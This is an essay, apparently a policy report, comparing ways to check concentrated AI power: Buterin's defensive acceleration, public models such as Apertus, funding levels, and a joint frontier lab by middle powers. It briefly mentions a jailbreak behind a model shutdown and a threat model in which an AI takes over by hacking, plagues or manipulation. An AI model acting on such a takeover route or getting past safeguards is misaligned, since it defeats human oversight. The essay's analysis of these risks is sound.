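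The evidence so far partly supports both sides. Kimi K3's strong performance against American models is roughly what Verdon's side would predict, but years of very fast progress have not ended the dominance of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia in the chip supply chain.

Buterin also draws on his experience with Ethereum. A program called Prysm once ran more than 70 percent of the network, which worried people who did not want it to depend on one codebase. Prysm's share later fell below 45 percent, which *My techno-optimism* attributes to a deliberate community campaign rather than to the market. If even people committed to decentralisation had to work at it, there is little reason to expect it to happen by default among AI companies.

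The two also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. According to Coinlive, Buterin said that he does not oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, but that it would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four.

### Technologies that serve both sides

Many technologies help both attackers and defenders, which makes it hard to know which to speed up. Buterin admits that any attempt to sort them will be imperfect, but he compares "defensive" to "freedom". People argue over whether high taxes reduce freedom or increase it by paying for a safety net, yet they don't abandon the idea of freedom. He thinks unclear cases are a reason to think harder about the principle of favouring defensive technology, not to drop it.

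That answer is good enough for air filters, which are hard to use as weapons, but it is much weaker for AI. The jailbreak behind the June shutdown showed that the list of flaws a maintainer needs is also useful to an intruder. Whether a model that finds such flaws favours defence depends on who gets it first and how quickly they can repair them. Buterin's principle isn't enough to settle that without evidence about how attackers and defenders use these models. He does offer one rule for AI itself, to build tools that keep responding to a person rather than agents that act alone, but the industry has largely done the opposite.

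### If superintelligence comes first

Buterin thought the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from people in the AI safety community. They argued that if AGI is three years away, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) another three, nobody has time to refit the world's buildings and secure its software, so someone must also slow the dangerous work.

He replies partly that defence still helps. An AI that tried to take over would probably have to hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and d/acc includes a defence against each. AI also helps people build those defences faster. But the successes he cites, such as the recovering ozone layer, involved problems that unfolded over decades, and a fast AI takeover would not leave time to learn from a first failure. He also conceded in 2023 that people using tools by hand could not keep up with a machine that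 thinks a thousand times faster. His long-term answer is to merge people with machines, starting with brain–computer interfaces, which is far more speculative than building defensive tools such as air testers.

*d/acc* proposes two fallbacks in case time is short, the milder of which is legal liability. Buterin prefers it to rules written around today's technology, such as California's SB 1047. He did not think the bill threatened open source, but it covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and he notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million.

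Buterin would place liability first on users, because they decide what an AI does, and then on the companies that build or host it, because many users could never pay for a catastrophe. More unusually, he would extend it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause catastrophic harm. If the July break-in at Hugging Face had led to a disaster, both OpenAI and Hugging Face might have had to pay. This would give every owner of a server or a laboratory a reason to secure it, though it seems harsh on a victim. Liability would not restrain armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI disaster and which governments tend to exempt from their own rules.

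If liability looked too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Manufacturers would build a security chip into industrial AI hardware, though not into consumer computers. The hardware would keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the signatories could not switch off a rival's data centres and spare their own.

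This equal treatment matters to Buterin because he distrusts plans that slow everyone except a favoured group. In nine small social media polls he ran in 2023, most respondents said they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years than let any single company, government or international body monopolise it.

But because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could withhold its signature and halt most of the world's AI, including the models that hospitals and network defenders rely on. This would centralise a great deal of power, which the programme is meant to avoid. Buterin treats both fallbacks as temporary, because whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop about five years later, and the defences would have to be ready by then.

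## The case for publicly funded and governed AI

Supporters of public AI want an elected government to fund or run AI that anyone can use. They trust such a government more than Buterin does, who distrusts any protection that depends on a central authority. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders are probably the best-known advocates of public AI, and Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* credits them with coining the phrase. They would keep the corporate models and add a public one.

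### The public option

The term "public option" comes from American health policy, where it means a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, a short essay on Schneier's website, gives two reasons for a public option in AI. A public model would guarantee everyone access, as roads and the postal service do. It would also set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that companies would have to match or beat, much as New Deal officials hoped public power would do for electricity.

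Suppose a city library can translate documents for free with a public model whose developers publish their training data. A company that wants to sell the library a translation service has to offer something better, and the librarian can ask why it keeps its own data secret. The public model puts this pressure on the company without anyone ordering it to change. But if the library also wants software written, and the public model writes it badly, the company faces no such pressure on that part of the sale.

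Cheap Chinese open-weight models already hold prices down, so a public model may have more influence through the standards it sets in areas other than price, such as training data. Companies often say they can't build a useful model without copyrighted or undisclosed data. If a public developer builds one without such data, that claim becomes harder to believe, at least for the tasks the public model does well.

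The case rests on incentives, since a public developer has no shareholders to satisfy. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a rival plan, in which the US government would take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic so that it could block harmful decisions from the boardroom and share the profits with the public. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) rejects the plan on the same grounds, arguing that a government with half the shares gains whenever the company grows, which gives it a reason to relax rules and suppress competitors. It cites Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies and whose government, it says, has been slower to act on climate as a result. It proposes taxing the companies instead, for example on the energy their data centres use, and keeping the public model separate.

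This is a good argument against shareholding. But a milder form also applies to the public option, because an agency that runs a model has a budget and a reputation to protect and may not welcome critics who threaten either.

### Compute, models and oversight of use

People use "public AI" to mean several things. In *Policy 101*, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir include publicly owned computing, data and models, as well as regulating private AI companies like public utilities. These approaches would check power in different ways.

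Public compute means chips that a public body owns and shares out. Most users of large open-weight models rent their machines, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon hold about two-thirds of the cloud market, according to *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (2024). A university with time on a public supercomputer could run such a model, or test a company's claims about its own model, without needing permission from any of the three. It would still need approval from whoever allocates the time, and the supercomputer would probably still run on Nvidia's chips.

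A public model gives people an alternative when a company raises its prices, changes its terms or loses permission to serve them. If the developers also publish the weights, the government that paid for the model can't withdraw it.

Public oversight of use means rules about what agencies and companies may do with AI, whoever built it. It requires no new model, and it is the only one of these measures that directly limits how anyone uses a frontier system. Congress could, for instance, enact the limits on domestic surveillance that Anthropic tried to keep in its contract. Schneier and Sanders, in *How to build AI for democracy*, want such regulation as well as public models, but they think Congress is too gridlocked to pass anything meaningful. They also argue that democratic governments should not make civic decisions with secret, proprietary technology, which is a reason to have a public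 model even where good rules exist.

### Apertus

Switzerland has gone furthest in building a public AI model. Researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two federal institutes of technology, worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre to release Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer, using 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can also take in images and audio, and has an optional mode for reasoning at length before answering.

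According to the project's technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the team releases the model's weights, training code and datasets, along with copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. The licence allows commercial use. The team trained only on openly available data and excluded pages whose owners had told web crawlers to stay away, including pages collected before the owners objected.

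They also publish a charter of principles for the model to follow, and they trained the smaller version on it. Apertus answered a prompt, and a second model used the charter to suggest improvements to the answer. The researchers then calculated how probable each word of the original answer would have been if Apertus had been given those suggestions, and adjusted its weights so that it produced similar probabilities without them. The smaller model's score on the project's own test of charter alignment rose from 56.8 to 66.7 percent. They left this stage out of the larger model's training because it seemed to make the model worse at mathematics, a problem they later traced to a configuration error.

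Anyone can read the charter setting out the values the developers aimed for, but that doesn't give them a vote on it. The second model was Alibaba's Qwen3.6, and any bias in its judgement may have passed into a model meant to strengthen Swiss independence.

Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, says in the release announcement, EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". He describes it as a trustworthy, transparent base on which organisations can build. Xu and colleagues report scores that support his account. The table gives results in percent for the larger Apertus, for OLMo 3.1, which AI2 also releases with its data and code, and for two open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, all with extended reasoning switched off.

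| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | OLMo 3.1 (32B) | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 76.5 | 80.1 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.1 | 35.3 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Swiss knowledge (SwitzerlandQA) | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

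None of these is a frontier model, and the other three have less than half as many weights as Apertus. Guessing would score about 25 percent on the science test because each question has four possible answers. Apertus does keep pace at following instructions, and its smaller version does this better than every other model of its size that the team tested. But Google's and Alibaba's models also do better on knowledge of Switzerland.

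The developers' strict data rules probably explain some of the gap, but they can't easily explain all of it, because OLMo is also fully open and does much better at mathematics and programming with half the weights. Apertus covers far more languages, and its clearest success is in this area. In a blind test, bilingual raters gave the smaller Apertus model 77 out of 100 for translating German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh. EuroLLM, a larger European model, scored 3.5, and a model from the French company Mistral scored zero. The raters came from the team and its professional contacts, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A company has little commercial reason to serve a language with so few speakers.

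Apertus has mostly attracted the users one would expect from these strengths. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads, at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred adapted versions. The canton of Ticino is moving to Apertus to translate administrative documents, and its migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits most. AI Singapore chose Apertus as the basis for a version of its Southeast Asian language model because it wanted to know exactly what data the developers had used. In September the Swiss company Proton added Apertus to its AI assistant. According to Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*, this gave the researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use.

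Others have held back. The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city, and told Ibrahim it had not used the model in any client project. Version 1.5 was better, but too many of its answers still contained claims that the sources did not support. In the developers' own tests, the larger model answered about 60 percent of short factual questions wrongly and 23 percent correctly, and declined to answer the rest. A public service that used Apertus to answer factual questions would need to give it reliable documents and check its answers.

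### How much money the projects have

Apertus was cheap. The wider Swiss AI Initiative started in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour), according to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*. The initiative also has 20 million Swiss francs from the ETH Domain, the group of federal institutes that includes both universities. At an assumed rental price of about $3 per GPU hour, the computing is worth about $30 million, which brings the initiative's total funding and computing to about $55 million.

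Current AI, a non-profit, has raised much more money but has so far built much less. It launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with €100 million from the French government. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that total commitments had passed $400 million by July 2026, and that the organisation hoped to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years. It had only just started spending. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, compares the goal to the World Wide Web, which is free to anyone, and says that the backers are funders rather than investors. They include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, but also Salesforce and Google DeepMind, even though the project is meant to be an alternative to companies like Google.

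The American projects supply computing rather than train their own models. The National AI Research Resource gives researchers and students access to chips, data and models that government agencies and companies contribute. A federal task force recommended in January 2023 that Congress spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation instead opened a pilot in January 2024 that relied heavily on donated resources. In 2025 it offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run a longer-lasting version. Schneier sees the resource as a possible foundation for a public option, according to *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation*, but it would need far more chips to train its own large model.

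CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for California, is at an earlier stage. It would be open to researchers and small companies, and preferably housed at the University of California. Legislators first included it in SB 1047, the vetoed AI safety bill, and then in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. Under SB 53, a consortium of 14 people is to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027. The law provides no money to build the cluster, and the design work will go ahead only if the legislature funds it.

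The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including the cost of serving its customers, and its spending has grown greatly since. At that 2024 rate, the money promised to Current AI would last three weeks, and the Swiss money about three days. The centre for the US research resource would get at most $7 million a year, which OpenAI spent in about nine hours. Even if Current AI reached its full target, it would have $500 million a year, or 7 percent of OpenAI's 2024 compute bill. A public developer doesn't need to match this spending to translate Romansh, but it can't set a baseline for the most capable models on these budgets.

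### Whether a government can check itself

A model that the state runs may be a poor check on the state. A federal public option in 2026 would have belonged to the same administration that blacklisted Anthropic for limiting the use of its models in surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials could have removed such limits from a public model without threatening a company.

Schneier and Sanders concede that people may not trust their government to control AI, and that public bodies can be corrupted. They answer that voters have more say over a democratic government than over a company, especially where customers have few alternatives. That is true, but elections are slow. The order that took Fable 5 offline took effect within hours, when the next presidential election was more than two years away. Schneier and Sanders also suggest that states, cities and non-profits build models, so that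 a national government would not control all of them. They warn that non-profits need so much money that companies can easily gain influence over them, citing OpenAI's history as an example.

Publishing a public model's weights seems a stronger safeguard than elections. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus on its own machines and has used it to build a search tool for years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Its journalists can trace what a politician has said on an issue and find where later actions contradict it. Taxpayers funded the model, but because Bajour has its own copy, Swiss officials can't take it away if the reporting embarrasses them. Bajour already had the motive to check officials, and the public developer gave it the means, which are the two things Madison's test requires. The government could still cut funding for Apertus 2.0, which the team plans for 2027, and Bajour's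 copy would then slowly become obsolete.

### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

Critics also doubt that governments should be training models at all. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses and likes Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Taylor, Kehler and colleagues (2025) object in *Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem* that governments are paying for expensive national infrastructure with no clear path to matching frontier models or to real autonomy. They prefer many small models that communities control and train on their own data.

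Public models' lag behind the frontier matters less for some uses than for others. Ticino's migration office needs accurate translation and confidentiality, and a model two years behind can provide both. An auditor using a weaker model to investigate an agency with frontier AI would be at a disadvantage, because the agency could produce misleading records faster than the auditor's model could detect them.

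Fully open AI projects also duplicate work. The Apertus, OLMo and EuroLLM teams have each paid to train a model from scratch. But such teams can reuse one another's data and methods, as AI Singapore did, which closed laboratories don't allow. Several states could also pool their money in a joint project.

A cheaper option is to adapt a model that someone else has trained. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the choices open to a government. Paying for each request to a company's service is quickest, but data leaves the government's networks and the company can change or withdraw the model. Running a dedicated copy in a government-approved cloud costs more to set up but removes much of that exposure. Fine-tuning an open-weight model costs far less than training one from scratch and gives the government full control of the result, though it usually can't find out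 what data the original was trained on. Lu and colleagues expect most governments to mix these approaches, buying for routine work and keeping more control over sensitive work. Their team isn't opposed to governments building their own models, since it includes Antoine Bosselut, one of the leaders of Apertus.

A careful contract may be enough for a government that only wants independence from an AI company. The Department of War, for example, had a copy of Claude that Anthropic could not alter or shut down, without having to train its own model. Citizens and newspapers can't negotiate such terms, and that is a better reason than government independence to spend public money on a model that anyone can download.

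Governments can also use their purchases to influence companies. Schneier and Sanders want them to refuse to buy from vendors that ignore principles of trustworthy AI. This would affect the strongest models immediately, which a public model at Apertus's level cannot do. But governments can use their buying power for other aims, and Hegseth used it to demand fewer restrictions. Regulation through a legislature is harder to repurpose like this because it has to pass in public. It is also much slower, and a government with no usable alternative may hesitate to enforce a rule if it could lose access to the best models as a result.

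### Safeguards against government control

Advocates of public AI have said more about why to build it than about how to keep governments from misusing it. Schneier and colleagues call for political oversight and public participation through democratic processes, but such oversight can easily become political control. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) lists several forms that public AI could take, from a national agency to a set of library-like organisations that offer access to many models. The libraries look safer, since a minister who wanted to cut off everyone's access would have to pressure all of them.

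An independent board can limit ministers' influence over developers. In Switzerland, the ETH Board, which supervises the federal institutes, has funded part of Apertus, and the researchers decide how to train it. California's consortium is to include academics, trade unions and public-interest groups as well as technical experts. Such a board's independence depends largely on who can dismiss its members and who sets its budget.

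Open audit is the most developed safeguard in Apertus. Because the team publishes its data and intermediate versions of the model, an outsider could ask the same political questions before and after each stage of training and see where the answers changed. The team also removed the trained refusals from its release candidates and gave those versions to outside evaluators, who could then test capabilities that the refusals might have hidden. An audit of the published model would not reveal that a ministry had quietly altered its own copy, so auditors would also need access to the systems that agencies use.

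Having several funders helps protect a project from a government that cuts its funding as punishment. American public broadcasting relied on one main federal source. Congress funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance, partly to shield it from political pressure, but in July 2025 it took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved. The corporation shut down soon afterwards. Current AI is funded by a government, foundations and companies, so it would survive the loss of any one of them more easily, but it has more backers to keep happy.

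Lu and colleagues give the same advice about suppliers, and recommend that governments spread their dependence across several providers of software, chips and energy. Switzerland has some reason to take this seriously, because Alps runs on Nvidia's chips and in January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped Swiss imports of advanced AI chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before it took effect.

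## The case for a joint frontier project by middle powers

Switzerland's AI initiative has about $55 million in funding and computing, while a frontier model costs billions. Few middle powers could afford that on their own, let alone again for each new generation, so some researchers want several of them to build a model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes one such plan. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI.

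### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues think a state without its own frontier AI must choose between what they call dependency and weakness. If it relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier's country can copy sensitive data, withhold the best versions or cut off the service. If it avoids foreign models, its economy and armed forces fall behind those of countries that use them. They worry most about public services, because citizens can't opt out of a tax office or hospital that runs on foreign AI, whereas a firm can change its supplier.

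Seven months later, the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave them a real example. According to Lawfare, the United States had never before applied export controls to a model rather than to chips. In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that officials wanted to fix a domestic cybersecurity problem and chose the quickest tool, without intending to hurt allies. If he is right, an ally could not have prevented the cut-off by being more cooperative.

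Open-weight models offer one way round the problem. Abecassis and colleagues accept that these models may be good enough for many commercial uses, but expect security agencies to block new releases once open models become dangerous enough, which would leave other countries with outdated ones. A country could also back a national champion, but it would pay the full cost of infrastructure that its neighbours are building too.

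### Sharing the cost of training

The argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty do. If ten governments split a $5 billion training run equally, each gets the whole model for $500 million. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

The blueprint describes "AI bridge powers", states with real strengths in AI but too small to stay at the frontier alone. It doesn't list members, but most of the computers it mentions are European. The shared computing pool would include Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 GPUs; Alice Recoque, a French one due in 2026; and five EU "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each, which the blueprint projected would be ready by 2027. Some training could run across sites in several countries, while researchers would gather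 in a few core facilities.

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and the leading cluster of chips cost $3 billion. If these costs kept growing at past rates, they would reach $6.6 billion and $20.6 billion in 2028. Each figure covers one run or one cluster rather than a year's work, and the training estimate excludes salaries. They also cite much higher forecasts, including Amodei's expectation that a single run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

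They don't think the partnership has to match American spending, and they point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. They suggest that the partnership concentrate on better algorithms and on reliability, which banks and hospitals need before they can use AI widely.

The founders would choose the legal form. The blueprint cites as precedents the European physics laboratory CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus, the ITER fusion reactor, the satellite operator Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive access in proportion. Governments would oversee the project, but appointed leaders would run it, so decisions would not need every government's agreement. The founders would also decide whether to license the finished models, run them centrally for members or publish the weights. The blueprint assumes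 licensing, though only for illustration. CERN, Airbus and Intelsat divide control very differently, so the founders would still face the hardest negotiations.

### The compute figures a year later

The blueprint puts the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI compute at 90 percent, and the EU's at 5 percent. Its American and Chinese figures match Segal's. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, cites Epoch AI for roughly the same combined share in June 2026, but this is not an independent check because Epoch is also the blueprint's source.

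The spending figures are badly out of date. Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Brookings expects capital spending by just five American companies to exceed $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI. The blueprint projected that the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion to build in 2026, but Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent a cluster from xAI.

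The gigafactories are also late. The European Commission opened the bidding only on 30 July 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*. It wants up to seven sites for about €30 billion, a third from public funds and the rest from private investors, but only about €1 billion was certain at that point. Five working gigafactories by 2027 now look very unlikely. The EU already has a network of smaller "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers, but *The European Union's AI Factories*, a study of thirteen of them by the think tank interface, finds that they suit research on medium-sized models.

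### How European governments responded to the withdrawal

European politicians reacted to the June withdrawal in ways that fit the blueprint's aims. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky called for the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK, according to Nolan. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can cut it off. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national security and defence.

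The Commission published the largest European plan on 3 June, before the withdrawal. This technology sovereignty package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. In September, 19 EU countries launched IPCEI-AI, a programme to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI, as Krempl (2026) reports in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*. On 25 November, CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reported a further plan. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, objects that the €50 billion fund depends on private investment that the EU cannot compel.

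None of these is a joint frontier laboratory. The closest Europe has come is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the Commission on 2 December. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) says it combines public compute with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as a non-profit laboratory with €800 million in private pledges over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

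EFAI's compute looks modest. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, puts it at 100 million GPU hours a year. If that is right, EFAI will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously, fewer than half as many as Jupiter. The laboratory is meant to study untried designs, such as models of the physical world. This follows the blueprint's advice to bet on new methods, but Leicht considers such bets long shots because a company with far more compute would probably find the breakthrough first.

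Europe may not have much time for projects that are unlikely to succeed. Two days before the launch, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). EFAI will need at least four of those months to open.

Europe also has Mistral, the Paris company that many politicians pinned their hopes on in June. Nolan calls it the EU's most credible contender, though its models trail the American ones. Nolan also reports that it was in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a $23.2 billion valuation. It has also borrowed $830 million, according to interface. In late October, The Next Web reported that Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many, although size alone is a poor guide to quality.

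Mistral's Large 4 gives European governments and companies a large open-weight model from a European developer. In the blueprint's terms, Mistral is a national champion, a developer that provides some independence but doesn't reach the frontier. Leicht proposes that a joint project absorb Mistral's staff and technology but not its management or brand, because he thinks the best researchers see Mistral as a company that has already tried and failed.

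### What reaching the frontier might cost

Leicht estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years, though he claims only that his figures are of the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| Three million advanced chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
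| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

All seven gigafactories, at 100,000 chips each, would supply less than a quarter of the chips. EFAI's initial funding is about one four-hundredth of the total. Leicht's estimate is far above the blueprint's, mainly because it covers years of experiments and the project's own use of AI for research, as well as the final training runs.

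Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would risk their relations with Washington. The laboratory would be organised like a private AI company, with the member states' treasuries owning most of it. Each government would appoint a senior politician as a "project czar", who would explain the laboratory to ministers and warn the laboratory about political limits. Leicht expects that the laboratory would produce its first model soon after the first clusters open, a few months behind the frontier, and that it might produce a frontier model about two years after launch.

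### Bargaining for access instead

Leicht doesn't expect governments to pay for this. He would rather they made themselves hard to cut off from American models, and in June he told 80,000 Hours how they could do it. A middle power would build data centres quickly and offer the capacity to American AI companies, which are short of it. In return, the companies would have to sell in the host country any model they sell in the United States. Leicht wants governments to sign these deals with the companies rather than with Washington, because companies with money tied up abroad would lobby against another cut-off.

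He would also protect the bottlenecks that AI developers depend on. These include ASML's lithography machines and South Korean memory chips, as well as the factories and clinical trials that turn an AI's drug design into a medicine. Governments would screen foreign takeovers to avoid selling such assets before understanding their value. Chatham House gives a similar warning, citing Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for just over $500 million.

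*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) adds that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. A country that uses foreign models well still depends on them, but it at least gains the productivity that the blueprint's "weak" state gives up.

Bottlenecks have given middle powers little leverage so far. The essayist guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that the Netherlands gained almost nothing from ASML's monopoly in export-control talks with Washington. The monopoly attracted American pressure instead, because the United States could retaliate in trade, finance and security. guywj's remedy, which nobody has tried yet, is to combine the bottlenecks so that Dutch machines, Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy all count in a single negotiation.

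### Comparing the two plans

Bargaining is much cheaper, since most of the assets already exist and tenants would help pay for the data centres. It could also bring results sooner, because the American models are ready to use. guywj would therefore try bargaining first and keep the coalition together for a joint project if bargaining failed. But Leicht told 80,000 Hours that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost of the project, so a year of failed bargaining might add $200 billion.

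If a joint project fell short of the frontier, its members would still have researchers, datasets, computing and officials who understood the technology. Abecassis and colleagues count these as real gains, but they concede that only frontier-level models would reduce a country's exposure to dependency and weakness. Leicht is more critical, and argues that if the United States locks its best models away, a laboratory a few months behind won't be able to study or copy them, and being second will help little. If the United States keeps its best models available, Leicht argues, importing them is cheaper than building rivals.

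Leicht's argument leaves out the events of June, when the best models were unavailable for 18 days. A hospital could probably have managed for that long with a model several months old, and Fortune concluded that customers of American AI now need at least a fall-back option. A model behind the frontier is therefore more useful than Leicht allows. But Mistral and the Chinese developers already publish such models, so the need for a fall-back is a weak reason to spend $500 billion on another one.

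If bargaining partly succeeded, middle powers would have good access most of the time but might lose it in an emergency. A foreign customer's contract with Anthropic could not have overridden the June directive, but the customer's government would at least have had something to withhold in return, such as data-centre capacity or chip equipment.

Other proposals are narrower. Brookings accepts that no coalition can match American spending and proposes concentrating on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than price. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe might do better with small, efficient models. If the best American models are only a few percentage points better, she doubts closing the gap is worth the cost. Her argument is less persuasive for cyber defence, where a small advantage may decide whether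 an attack succeeds.

### Control, speed, staff and chips

The project would have many owners, and Washington could try to buy them off one at a time, for example by offering one of them data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht proposes making members hand over most of their money and infrastructure at the start, on terms that prevent them from taking it back. This would deter members from leaving but make governments more reluctant to join. guywj is right to reply that a bargaining coalition could break up in the same way, but its members would lose far less.

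European governments are also slow to build. Abecassis and colleagues want decisions made without the long search for consensus that has held back some earlier joint projects. Leicht points to the 2022 gas crisis, when Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months. European states have finished large shared projects before, including the Galileo satellite-navigation system, but a frontier laboratory would have to move at roughly Germany's pace. Germany acted quickly because it faced a winter without Russian gas, and losing access to Fable 5 for 18 days was not a comparable emergency.

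According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The count includes people who left those countries long ago, so it shows how many researchers a joint project might try to recruit rather than how many would join. The blueprint proposes to attract them with a public mission and good salaries. Leicht relies more on money and would pay a team of roughly 3,000 enough to make up for the shares they would give up at American companies. He also points out that AI agents already do much of the work at frontier laboratories. The project would have to rent these agents from its American rivals until it had built its own, and the rivals could refuse.

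Access to American chips is the hardest problem. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their compute plans assume continued access to advanced hardware, much of which American companies sell. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", under which the coalition would stop supplying the lithography machines and materials that American chipmakers need if Washington stopped the sale of chips. This would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue. Leicht calls the plan highly risky, and the Dutch experience with ASML suggests he is right. The shield would also use up the leverage that his bargaining strategy needs, so a coalition could not easily pursue both plans at full strength.

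Depending on foreign chips is still safer than depending on a foreign AI service, because chips already installed in a European data centre would keep working for years after an export ban. But a ban would stop the project from growing, and it would soon fall behind the frontier.

### One more powerful owner

Bengio told Fortune that he didn't want a world of "two hegemons who each control part of the world". A successful joint project would add a third power. Countries outside the coalition would have another supplier, and the existing two would have more reason to treat customers well. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that a group of states with different interests would find it harder than a single government to withhold its models from everyone else. But they want the project's leaders to act without waiting for consensus, which would weaken the protection that the members' disagreements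 provide.

The project could easily concentrate power inside the member countries. In Leicht's version, treasuries own the laboratory, security agencies protect it, and it buys roughly half of the existing AI sector. Governments might also need protectionist measures to get companies to use its models. The coalition would have the means and the motive to resist Washington, as Madison's test requires, but little motive to restrain its own governments. A French journalist investigating a ministry might have more to fear from a laboratory partly owned by the French state than from one in California.

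How well the project checked concentrated power would depend largely on who could use its models. If the founders licensed them only to member governments and approved companies, the project would be one more concentrated holder of frontier AI, although several states would share control of it. Publishing the weights would make the models available to many more people, including both journalists and attackers. Between these options, the founders could guarantee access for their own courts, parliaments and auditors, which would otherwise depend on the goodwill of a laboratory that their governments own.

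## Sharing frontier access with courts, legislatures and watchdogs

A government could require the companies that build frontier models to let courts, parliaments and auditors use them, without setting up a new laboratory. This would cost far less than a joint project. The companies would keep their technical lead, but the people who oversee both the companies and the government could work with the same models.

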